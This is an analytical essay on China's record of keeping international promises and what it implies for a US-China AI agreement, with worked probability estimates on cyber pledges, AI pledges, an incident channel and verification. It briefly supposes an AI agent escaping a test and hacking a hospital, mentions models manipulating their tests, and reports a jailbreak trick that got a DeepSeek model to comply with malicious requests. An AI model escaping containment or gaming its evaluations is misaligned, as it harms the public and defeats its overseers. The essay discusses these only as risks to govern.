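A rough way to allow for all this is to assume some yearly chance that the old evidence has stopped applying. Take a breach that, when fresh, would lower an observer's confidence that the state is reliable from 50% to 17%. If there is a 5% chance each year that changes have returned the matter to even odds, the evidence still applies after twenty years with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The observer's estimate should then be

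0.36 × 17% + 0.64 × 50% ≈ 38%

After ten years it would be about 30%. The 5% is a guess, and an analyst would do better to ask whether anything important has changed. But the calculation at least prevents a very old breach or kept promise from counting as much as a new one.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

China's 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft resembles a possible AI agreement more closely than most of its promises do, because it concerned valuable technology, a breach was easy to hide, and the other party was the United States. On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) announced the results of his talks with President Obama. As Conventus Law (2015) quotes the text, neither country would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing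 competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

This was a narrow political commitment. To show a breach, an accuser has to establish that someone stole the information by hacking, that the government did it or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was commercial. The pledge did not cover spying for military or diplomatic purposes, or theft by a bribed employee. According to Rennack and Theohary, in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, the two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious activity and to promote norms for state behaviour online. The Congressional Research Service adds that officials were to meet twice a year to review how well those requests were answered.

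#### What FireEye counted

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn*, the most widely quoted evidence on what happened next. It followed 72 groups of hackers that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to May 2016 it found 262 successful network intrusions, 182 of them into American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the number of intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. These monthly figures must include intrusions that began earlier and were still going on, since 60 or 70 new ones a month would have passed 262 within half a year.

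FireEye's data showed that the decline in Chinese cyber-espionage started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Activity dropped again just before Xi's visit, perhaps to avoid embarrassment. Many people still concluded that the pledge had worked. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story, reported the view of security executives and government advisers that China appeared to be abiding by it. Even a FireEye author later blurred the order of events, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* that the decline coincided with the agreement.

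Intrusions also continued afterwards. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, including those of semiconductor makers, an aerospace company and a healthcare organisation. Few of these cases were clear violations. In several, FireEye did not see the hackers take any data, and in others they sought navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses, so their purpose was uncertain. FireEye also doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups equally, since they included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

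#### Why did the intrusions fall?

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against foreign officials, and Chinese hacking began to decline soon after. In 2015 Obama created a power to sanction hackers and was reportedly preparing to use it on Chinese companies. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some in his administration saw the decline as proof that their approach had worked. On this account, Beijing was already cutting back before it pledged to, and the pledge made the change formal. The pledge may still have helped to keep the number of attacks low. One group that FireEye followed stopped attacking organisations in the United States but went on breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan, which looks like restraint towards the United States alone.

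Xi was centralising control over the armed forces and punishing officers who used state resources for private ends, which would have reduced freelance hacking whatever he had promised Obama. The timing only partly fits this explanation. His campaign against corruption began before the decline in hacking, but he created the new military branch responsible for cyber operations on the last day of 2015, after most of the decline had happened.

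The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* warns that Chinese hackers may simply have become stealthier. FireEye and others had exposed several Chinese groups from 2013 onwards, and at least one group switched to tools that were harder to detect. But concealment would have to be very effective to explain the figures on its own. If FireEye's detection rate had halved from 60% to 30%, a drop from 70 recorded intrusions to 5 would still mean that real intrusions fell by 86%, from about 117 to 17. John Carlin, the Justice Department official in charge of national security cases, also confirmed the decline, and he had access to more than one company's data.

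These explanations are compatible, and FireEye credited Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure. A better test of the pledge would compare American companies with similar companies in countries to which China had made no such promise. If the pledge mattered, intrusions should have fallen faster in the United States. FireEye did not publish separate monthly figures for the two groups, and the comparison would soon have become difficult because China made similar promises to Britain and the G20 before the end of 2015.

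#### Later accusations

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The following month American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with working with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, to steal from more than 45 technology companies and many other targets. In July 2021 they announced charges against four more people, three of them alleged officers of the ministry, over a campaign that ran from 2011 to 2018. China's foreign ministry called the 2018 accusations fabricated and said that the government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets.

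An indictment sets out only the prosecution's case, and both of these mix conduct before and after September 2015. Britain, Japan and other American allies publicly supported the 2018 accusation, which makes it more credible, although they may have relied on some of the same intelligence. Another case did go to trial, and in 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. This was commercial espionage by the Chinese state after the pledge, but the pledge covered only hacking, and Xu had mainly tried to recruit an engineer.

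Whichever explanation is right, detected intrusions fell steeply between 2014 and 2016, the pledge did not start the decline, and FireEye's figures cannot show whether China kept the pledge, because they count intrusions of every kind and end eight months after it was made. Chinese state hackers probably broke the pledge later.

The lesson depends heavily on the choice of end date. Suppose that a reliable state would have shown so few intrusions in the first eight months 90% of the time, and an unreliable one, under the same threat of sanctions, 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises an observer's confidence that the state is reliable from 50% to 55%. Suppose also that accusations as serious as the later ones are four times as likely against an unreliable state. The combined ratio is then 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3, and the observer's confidence should fall to 23%. People who cite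 the pledge as a success in 2016 and people who cite it as a failure in 2018 may be describing the same record up to different dates.

### Choosing comparable cases for AI

If reliability varies by field, a state's record is most useful where past promises put it under pressures similar to those the new promise would create. For a hypothetical agreement not to train AI models above a specified level of capability, four questions help to find comparable cases.

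- How much strategic value would cheating have? A secret lead in AI could bring large military and economic advantages, so compliance with a promise about soybeans is a poor guide.
- How easily could a state conceal a breach? Large data centres are visible from above and use a great deal of electricity, but outsiders can't see what their computers are doing.
- Must companies act, or only the state? Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba train many of China's leading models, so Beijing would have to restrain them as well as its own agencies. A breach could then come from weak control instead of bad faith.
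- What would it cost to be caught? The United States could resume its own training, and it could add sanctions.

A state's treaty record can depend on how well it controls its companies, as China's did under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas whose production the protocol had banned worldwide from 2010, were rising again. Other scientists traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where foam manufacturers had been using the gas illegally. China tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell. The episode is evidence of how well China controls its factories and how it responds when foreigners catch them breaking the rules, but it is weak evidence of what China would do with a secret military advantage.

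| Case | Strategic value of cheating | Ease of concealment | Who must act | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical AI limit | High | Fairly high | Companies and the state | High: rivals resume, sanctions |
| 2015 hacking pledge | High | High | State agencies and hired hackers | Moderate: sanctions |
| Nuclear test moratorium | High | High only for small tests | The state | High: rivals resume testing |
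| CFC-11 ban | Low | Moderate | Mostly companies | Low to moderate |
| Phase One purchases | Low | Very low | Companies, many state-owned | Moderate: tariffs |
| Hong Kong | High | Very low | The state | Low to moderate |
| WTO rulings | Usually low | Usually low | Mostly the state | Moderate: tariffs |

These ratings are rough, and people could reasonably dispute several. But none of the six past cases matches the AI limit on all four questions. The hacking pledge matches on value and concealment, and partly on who must act. The nuclear moratorium matches on value and cost, and on concealment if the tests are small enough. The purchases and the WTO rulings, which have the best data, match least.

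An analyst can give closer cases more weight by raising each likelihood ratio to a power equal to the share of the four questions on which the case matches. The critic of the Phase One shortfall had a ratio of 0.21 and ended at 17%. If that case matches on only one of the four questions, the ratio for AI becomes 0.21^0.25, or about 0.68, and the probability falls only to 40%. The hacking pledge, with a ratio of 0.3 and two matches, gives 0.3^0.5, or about 0.55, and a probability of 35%. Weighting the four questions equally is arbitrary, and the analyst should choose the weights before looking at how the cases turned out.

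Giving more weight to the closest cases cannot make up for missing evidence, because the outcomes of the two closest, the nuclear moratorium and the hacking pledge, are also the hardest to establish.

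## What China's AI pledges can and cannot show

China's promises about AI are more relevant evidence than its conduct on soybeans or hacking, because nobody has to guess whether the field is similar enough. But China made the first of them only in November 2023, none is binding, and most are so mild or vague that it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

### What China has promised

The Chinese state has made four main AI pledges to other governments.

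- On 1 November 2023, at a summit in Britain, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Their agenda included "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" and "building respective risk-based policies across our countries".
- On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the White House's wording, and Beijing's summary of the meeting made the same point.
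- In September 2026, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI. They also agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the words of the Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).
- On 19 November 2026 Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. American officials said afterwards that the two had agreed on guardrails for AI and on human involvement in military decisions.

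Almost any AI regulation would satisfy the Bletchley Declaration, because its signatories recognised that their approaches "may differ". China published a framework for governing AI risks in September 2024 and a second version a year later. It also nominated an expert to the panel that advises on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. But China was already regulating AI when it signed the declaration, so the pledge required almost no change in its behaviour.

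The nuclear pledge is probably shallow too. The United States had adopted the same rule for itself in 2022, and Xi is unlikely to want a computer to decide when to use his arsenal. The wording also leaves open how far a leader may depend on software. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles still makes the decision, but may have little control over it. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* noted in May 2026 that little further cooperation had followed the Lima statement.

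China has clearly kept one smaller promise. In May 2026 its foreign ministry confirmed that Xi and Trump had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first round took place shortly before Xi's September visit, as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Chinese state radio report, 总台环球资讯广播's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026). But holding talks requires China to give up almost nothing, so an unreliable state would be almost as likely to do it as a reliable one, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

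### American and Chinese accounts of the 2026 meetings

The two governments described the September meeting in similar terms and the November meeting in quite different ones.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Next exchange by November 2026 | Next exchange in November 2026 |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides will call it "super intelligence" | Calls it AI throughout |
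| Guardrails (November) | The leaders agreed on joint guardrails | Not mentioned |
| Military decisions (November) | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | AI in general should stay under human control |

The disagreement over the name is trivial but a useful test, because anyone can check it. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), a White House fact sheet said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list came out within a day and used "AI", as did the Chinese-language original, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). If this was a promise, China broke it almost immediately, but more likely Beijing never thought it had promised anything.

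Similarly, Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the White House said China had agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. None of the eight points on the Chinese list mentions coal. An analyst who recorded this as a Chinese promise would be relying on the American account.

The incident channel is better attested because both governments announced it, but neither text defines an incident. Stan reports that before the summit the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, which would be a fairly narrow category. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and broke into a foreign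 hospital's computers, Beijing could argue that this was a matter for the police.

#### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

Almost all the evidence for the November understandings comes from Americans. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Trump said the day after the meeting that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Nobody has said what the guardrails would be, so neither country can breach them yet.

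The claim about military decisions comes from a television interview with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him giving several versions: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own targets after a general has ordered the attack would break the first version, might break the second, and would comply with the third.

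In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should cooperate against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. Xi's phrase wasn't new. A Chinese speech from July 2026, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had already said that AI should be "always under human control".

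Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, did approve a written declaration in Shenzhen that day. Its four points, set out in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risks, but not AI. AI's absence is slight evidence that the AI understandings were informal, though Russia may not have been part of that conversation. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply even with the written declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

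It is hard to prove that a state broke a promise that only the other side reported, because the accuser needs a text that the accused accepts. Suppose China deployed a fully autonomous weapon in 2027. Washington could quote Bessent, and Beijing could reply that its own record contains no such promise. Observers should therefore list the military understanding as an American report of a Chinese pledge until Beijing confirms it. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

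If Beijing does confirm the pledge, its depth will depend on which version China accepts. China told a UN conference in 2022 that it would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but described these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Very few armies would want such a weapon. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't always mean that a person approves each attack. Bessent's first version would therefore require a real change from both countries, while the third might require none.

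The dialogue offers an earlier test, since both governments expected another exchange by the end of November. Neither Reuters nor Xinhua mentioned one in its account of the Shenzhen meeting, but officials may have met without publicity. Trump and Xi are also due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where a joint text could settle what they agreed.

### What companies have promised

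In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Three of the 20 are Chinese: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level.

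In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of safety commitments. An industry alliance with close ties to China's industry ministry organised the commitments. The companies promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. These promises resemble parts of the Seoul text but do not oblige a company to set risk thresholds or stop development.

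#### Have they kept these promises?

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025. All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments, and none was Chinese. By this count, all three Chinese signatories and five of the 17 others had not published one ten months after the deadline.

If nationality made no difference, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among the eight without a framework is

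(8 × 7 × 6) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 5%

So the gap is probably not just chance, but something other than nationality could explain it. The companies that published include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have large legal and policy departments, while the three Chinese signatories were start-ups.

Publishing a framework is also the easy part. Western companies have had trouble with the rest:

- In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model several weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Dozens of British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.
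- xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit, promised a final version within three months, and took about six.
- In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped an earlier promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company announced this openly, so it looks more like an exit from its own policy than a secret breach.

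Evidence on the 17 Chinese companies is patchy. In September 2025 DeepSeek published safety test results alongside a scientific paper on its R1 model, which is some evidence that it was doing the testing it had promised. That same month a US government testing centre reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. This reflects poorly on the model's safety, but DeepSeek's promise to test its models did not require a particular score. The testing centre also belonged to a rival government, although other laboratories can repeat the experiment because DeepSeek's models are freely available.

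In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked experts to grade eight AI companies on their general safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest mark, a C+. Zhipu (now called Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D or a D−, about the same as xAI and Meta. The grades suggest that the gap between the best and worst American companies is about as large as the gap between American and Chinese companies. However, they depend partly on how much a company discloses, and they don't measure whether companies kept their word.

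#### Why a company's failure is not a breach by China

When Zhipu missed its deadline, China did not break a promise, because the Chinese government had not made one. International law normally holds a state responsible for a company's conduct only if the company is exercising public authority or acting under the state's instructions, direction or control. The same applies to xAI and the United States.

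The distinction between Beijing's record and that of Chinese companies holds even though Beijing has the power to make those companies publish frameworks. It never promised to use that power, and a state isn't unreliable for failing to do something it never said it would do. The distinction would narrow under a treaty that required governments to make their companies comply. A company's violation could then show that the government had failed in its own duty, as the illegal production of CFC-11 raised doubts about China's enforcement of the Montreal Protocol.

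### The pledges compared

| Pledge | Who promised | Binding? | Depth | Who could see a breach | Known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | China, 27 other states and the EU | No | Very low | Anyone, but almost nothing would be a breach | China has published AI risk policies |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | China and the United States | No | Low | Intelligence agencies, perhaps | No public evidence of a breach |
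| AI dialogue, 2026 | China and the United States | No | Very low | Both governments, and the public if they announce meetings | First round held; November round unconfirmed |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | China and the United States | No | Low to moderate | The other government, if it learns of an incident | Announced by both; "incident" undefined |
| Guardrails, 2026 | Both, according to Trump | No | Unknown | Nobody, until there is a text | No published content |
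| Humans in military decisions, 2026 | Both, according to Bessent | No | Low to high, depending on the version | Almost nobody | Not in Xinhua's account |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | No | Moderate | Anyone for publication; mainly insiders for the rest | 12 frameworks by December 2025, none Chinese |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | No | Low to moderate | Mainly insiders and regulators | Some published tests |

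The promises that outsiders can check most easily require the least of China. The military pledge could be demanding, but a breach would be very hard to detect. The same weapon can often operate with or without human approval, and switching between the two may take only a software change. An inspector could therefore examine the weapon without learning how it would operate in a war.

### Two years of the incident channel

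The incident channel is a good worked example because it will soon have a history. If it opens in early 2027, what would outsiders have seen by early 2029?

Whether or not China kept its promise to warn Washington of a serious incident, the two governments would have named contact officials and tested the line. If an incident had occurred in China, Chinese officials would either have warned Washington, probably in private, or kept it quiet. A newspaper reader would see much the same thing in both cases, unless somebody leaked the story. There might also have been no incident to report.

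We can use invented numbers to calculate how strong the silence would be as evidence about China's reliability. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious incident in China within the two years. A reliable China would report it 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 20% of the time. If China hides an incident, outsiders find out 20% of the time.

The chance that the public learns of a hidden incident is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1% if China is reliable, and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 8% if it is not. The last column shows the probability that China is reliable after each observation, for someone who started at 50%.

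| Observation | Probability if China is reliable | If it is unreliable | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that China is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden incident comes to light | 99% | 92% | 1.08 | 52% |
| A hidden incident comes to light | 1% | 8% | 0.13 | 11% |
| Washington receives a warning | 45% | 10% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Washington receives no warning | 55% | 90% | 0.61 | 38% |

Two quiet years would raise the public's confidence that China is keeping its pledge only from 50% to 52%, which would not prove either that China keeps its AI promises or that the channel is a sham. The American government would learn more because it would know whether a warning had arrived. For Washington, silence would count somewhat against China, though it could also mean that nothing had happened. A single warning about a serious and embarrassing incident would be much better evidence of China's reliability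 than years of cordial meetings. But Washington might well keep that warning secret, leaving the best evidence in China's favour out of the public record.

China's conduct under similar arrangements is mixed. The International Health Regulations, which are binding, require states to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of possible international health emergencies within 24 hours of assessing them. In March 2013 China reported human infections with a new strain of bird flu, H7N9, and won praise for promptly sharing its genetic sequence. But on 31 December 2019 WHO learned about the outbreak in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. Chinese laboratories had the new coronavirus's genetic sequence for more than a week before one team published it without official permission. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister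 refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

These cases suggest that China may be least willing to communicate when an incident is embarrassing or relations are tense, which is when the AI channel would matter most. But they are all famous cases, and a fair test would need a full list of China's health notifications and hotline calls.

### Whether a deal needs trust

People such as Dodge and Hochberg, who think that past conduct rules out a deal, can point out that none of these pledges has yet required China to give anything up. Their argument is strongest against a limit on AI development without inspections. The rest of the world would then have only China's promise to rely on, and a secret lead in AI might be worth more to Beijing than anything it could lose through sanctions. The argument is weaker against every possible deal, because some agreements would be useful even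 if China cheated. For example, a warning about an escaped AI system would help the country that receives it even if the sender were hiding other things.

Other sceptics of Beijing are willing to test whether it keeps its promises. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), which covers relations in general after the May summit, expects future engagement to consist partly of "testing commitments". For AI, that would mean starting with promises whose results Washington can check and delaying those where a breach would be disastrous.

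Some people, including MIRI in its memo, see Chinese statements as an opening. The official newspaper *People's Daily* called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai says that preventing AI risks may "transcend bilateral geopolitical interests". Like the statements in the memo, both are very weak evidence of reliability.

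An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is somewhat better evidence. According to Jacquesthibs, it warned in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The journal is written mainly for party officials, so the warning is less likely to have been meant to impress foreigners. However, the essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. It may suggest that Beijing wants to avoid a catastrophe, which would give China a reason to keep an agreement, but it can't show that this reason would outweigh the temptation to get ahead.

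Chinese writers also doubt American promises. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, state media and commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was winning, and predicted that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. This didn't break any AI pledge, but it probably confirmed the view that Americans talk about shared risks while trying to hold China back.

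This distrust has other causes. The United States has left many agreements, and a future president could drop whatever Trump agrees to. Americans who ask whether China would keep a deal seldom consider China's reasons to doubt the United States. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The state radio report quotes Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, as saying that reciprocity means one side can't have all the rights while the other has all the duties. In practice, inspections would have to cover OpenAI and Anthropic as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

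Some people want arrangements that depend less on trust, including Dong Ting, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School who formerly led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman argues that the two countries do not need to agree about surveillance, censorship or values, because neither would benefit from losing control of an AI system. Wagman proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. Both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of development when the signs appear.

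Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice. But most of the proposed warning signs are visible only from inside a company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, though Wagman notes that they would not by themselves reassure a rival government.

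Wagman's old field has a partial precedent. Since 2007, China has belonged to the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. The standards aren't legally binding, but foreign assessors visit each member and publish their findings, and a poor assessment can make banks wary of the country. Assessors visited China in 2018 and published serious criticisms in 2019. China has accepted foreign scrutiny of a sensitive industry, though it would have far more to hide in its most advanced AI laboratories.

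### What verification changes

Verification makes cheating more likely to be detected, so China's past treaty record matters less. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that China would try to cheat on an AI limit, and an optimist puts it at 10%.

| Detection rate | Sceptic's estimate of undetected cheating | Optimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 8% |
| 90% | 6% | 1% |

With weak inspections, the two are 40 percentage points apart, so their disagreement about China's history matters a great deal. Strong inspections narrow the gap to 5 points, and both might sign without either changing their mind about China.

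Strong inspections would also produce new evidence faster. In the incident-channel example, raising the chance of discovering a hidden incident from 20% to 80% would increase the likelihood ratio of two quiet years from 1.08 to 1.41. An observer who began at 50% would then reach 59% instead of 52%. China's willingness to accept the inspections would itself be some evidence in its favour.

Verification may also deter cheating. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if someone catches it, and d the detection rate. If getting caught also means losing the gain, cheating pays on average when

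(1 − d)·G > d·L

So inspectors need a detection rate of at least G / (G + L). This is 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, and 80% if the gain is four times the loss. If a secret lead in AI would be worth 99 times the loss from the harshest possible punishment, it is 99%, which no inspectorate could promise. The amount of verification an agreement needs therefore depends on how decisive people think a lead in AI would be, which cannot be learned from any record of past treaties.

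Inspectors can count chips in declared data centres, but a state might still run undeclared ones, disguise a forbidden training run as ordinary commercial work, or continue research that needs few chips. Inspectors would also raise some false alarms. If an honest state had a 5% chance each year of being wrongly accused, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one false accusation within ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An agreement would need a way to investigate accusations before either side used one as a reason to leave.

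Inspectors also cannot prevent a sudden exit. None of China's current AI pledges requires notice of withdrawal, and a country that stopped training advanced models would still have its chips, data and engineers. It could resume within weeks, whereas a country that has destroyed its missiles needs years to rebuild them. A treaty could require six months' notice, as the ABM Treaty did, and keep inspectors in place throughout that period.
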